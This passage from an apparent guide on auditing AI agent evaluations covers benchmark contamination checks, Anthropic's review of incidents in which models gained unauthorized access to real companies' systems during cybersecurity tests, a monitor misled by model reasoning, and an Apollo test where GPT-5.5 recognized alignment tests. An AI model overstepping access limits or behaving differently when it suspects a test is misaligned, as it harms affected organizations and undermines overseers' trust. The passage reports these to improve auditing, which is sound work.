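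All the starting hashes from October are correct, but 80 from November are wrong. On one of the eight machines, the reset had left the previous trial's table in place. Someone had switched the hash check to "warn" while debugging, so the trials ran anyway. Of these 80 trials, 70 passed, many of them because the booking was already on the right flight. The evaluator reruns all 80 from clean tables, including those that passed, and gets 40 passes. The November total falls to 580 passes, or 58%.

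| | October | November | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 54% | 61% | 7 points |
| With the same grader | 56% | 61% | 5 points |
| After the 80 reruns | 56% | 58% | 2 points |

The evaluator finds no other problems in the replays or the control agents' runs. Both runs used the same reasoning settings, and neither log shows any dropped reasoning, so the evaluator skips the sixth check. A sample of transcripts shows no cheating. The remaining 2 points are therefore probably due to the model or to chance.

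With the variances and correlation assumed earlier for comparing two airline agents, this gap has a standard error of 2.2 points for new starts and a 95% interval from about −2 to 6. The evaluator can report that the new model scored 2 points higher but can't claim that it is better. An 80% chance of detecting a true 2-point gain would require about 1,900 starts with five trials each. New starts would also address the concern that the October conversations passed through the provider's servers before the November model came out.

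The size of each share depends partly on the order of the corrections. If the evaluator had instead regraded November with the old grader, the grader's share might have been 1 or 3 points, because the two models may differ in how often they waive the fee. The report should therefore state which grader the evaluator used for the comparison.

Other symptoms point to other mixtures of state:

| Symptom | What got mixed | Test that tells them apart |
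|---|---|---|
| Later trials of a start pass more often than the first | Environment states of two trials | Compare starting hashes; reverse the task order |
| The agent uses a booking number before the customer gives it | An old conversation held by the provider and the new trial | Search the first request for old identifiers; repeat with a new conversation |
| The transcript contains "moved", but the grader finds flight 201 | A claim in the transcript and the environment state | Compare the table's hash before and after the call |
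| The agent forgets a fact that appears in the transcript | The transcript and the model's context | Read the exact request for that call |
| Scores fall after a change of account or routing service | A complete transcript and an incomplete reasoning state | Count the dropped reasoning items; run some trials directly with the provider |
| The agent knows the expected flight before any lookup | The evaluator's private files and the context | Search the requests for the marker string |
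| A recorded pass fails when replayed on another day | The simulated world and the computer's real clock | Set the simulated clock to the recorded time before each step |
| Models with readable reasoning get higher marks for the same actions | The reasoning state and the evidence for the score | Grade again with the reasoning removed |

### Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs

An audit can also look for harm that nobody noticed at the time. On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity evaluations for runs in which Claude had reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, across six runs, in which a model gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems.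 Anthropic had identified all three by the second day.

The records showed what the models had received and done. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration in environments from Irregular, an outside evaluation company, had left the connection open. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 hadn't detected the intrusions.

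In a September follow-up, Anthropic explained that its first search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. It noticed them in August while assembling material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs such as public internet addresses and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

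Anthropic also withdrew part of its explanation. In July it had claimed, mainly on the basis of repeated statements in Claude's reasoning, that Claude believed the real systems were part of the exercise. In September it said this evidence did not justify such strong claims. When researchers showed Mythos 5 the tool results from its run one at a time, it judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the run, it had clearly made that judgment in its reasoning for only 1% of its actions.

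The reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors. It flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when the monitor could read the reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't. But with the research model, the monitor caught the incident only because the model wrote about the harm in its reasoning. An audit should therefore search the actions both with and without the reasoning.

Anyone who may have to search old runs needs an index of every run with its measured network access, to identify which transcripts to search. An index of intended network policies would have been wrong for exactly the runs that mattered. Network logs from outside the environment would provide a second source. If the search is automated, the auditor can plant known cases to estimate how many it misses.

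The index should link each run to the version of the environment it used. A commentary in SC Media recommends that customers ask for a dated record of these links and a contractual right to have old runs checked against any configuration later found to be faulty. Otherwise, the logs may expire before anyone looks, or the team that ran the test may not know which build it used. The same commentary reports that Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to one issue in one evaluation scenario, while Anthropic describes three different scenarios in its July report. A list of runs and configurations could show whether the accounts conflict or the two companies only use the word "scenario" differently.

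### Who can see what

Anthropic could search these records because it held them. Outside evaluators and the public usually see much less:

| Record | Model developer | Outside evaluator | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reasoning | Full access | Usually a summary; more by agreement | Usually a summary or nothing |
| Transcripts | Its own tests | Its own tests; the developer's by agreement | Selected or redacted examples |
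| Exact model version | Full access | A name and a run date | Often only a name |
| Held-out starts | Whatever passes through its servers | Full access to its own | Nothing until release |
| Scores and settings | Its own | Its own | Whatever the evaluator publishes |

In a summary of their October 2026 paper *Emerging Trends in AI Agent Evaluation*, Chen, Rabanser and colleagues describe the switch from raw to summarized reasoning as an access issue for independent evaluators. They say independence also depends on money, access to models and freedom from retaliation. Some agents each cost tens of thousands of dollars to test on a single benchmark, ExploitBench.

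Access to a model's reasoning can change how people interpret a result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how Apollo, an outside evaluator, tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform if a high score might block its release. The model answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognized an alignment test, compared with none in the control condition. Its good behaviour may therefore be weaker evidence of how it acts when it doesn't suspect a test. OpenAI says that METR and Apollo have had access to reasoning in its evaluations since GPT-5.

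OpenAI recommends that outside reports state the claim, the kind of tasks, the system tested, the budget, how the evaluators tried to bring out the system's best performance, and how they checked for problems such as cheating and refusals. The airline's manifest omits the claim but should include it, because "this agent can handle flight changes" and "this model is better than the last one" require different set-ups. In one UK AISI cyber test that OpenAI cites, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest limit, so the score there is a lower bound on what the model can do.

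OpenAI makes these disclosures "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns". Some of those concerns are legitimate. Competitors could train on raw reasoning, customers' conversations may contain private data, and developers could tune their agents to published held-out starts. But a company could also use this exception to withhold an embarrassing transcript, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the concern was legitimate.

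Staged access is one way to deal with this. Before the run, the airline's evaluator publishes the seed commitment and its rules for handling reruns and cheating. It publishes the manifest, costs and failure counts with the score, using hashes in place of any secret prompts. At the same time, auditors who have signed a confidentiality agreement get the starting states, the full transcripts and whatever reasoning the provider will share. Once the evaluator retires the starting states, it releases the seeds, the generator and the transcripts, with personal data removed.

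In the meantime, the public still has to trust the auditors, so the terms of their agreement with the developer matter. METR's agreement with Anthropic gives it access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and both sides can agree to extend it. The airline's auditors should also be able to choose which trials to open and to publish their conclusions without the developer's approval. They could then report, for example, that 12 of 50 trials failed to replay, without revealing any of the held-out starts.
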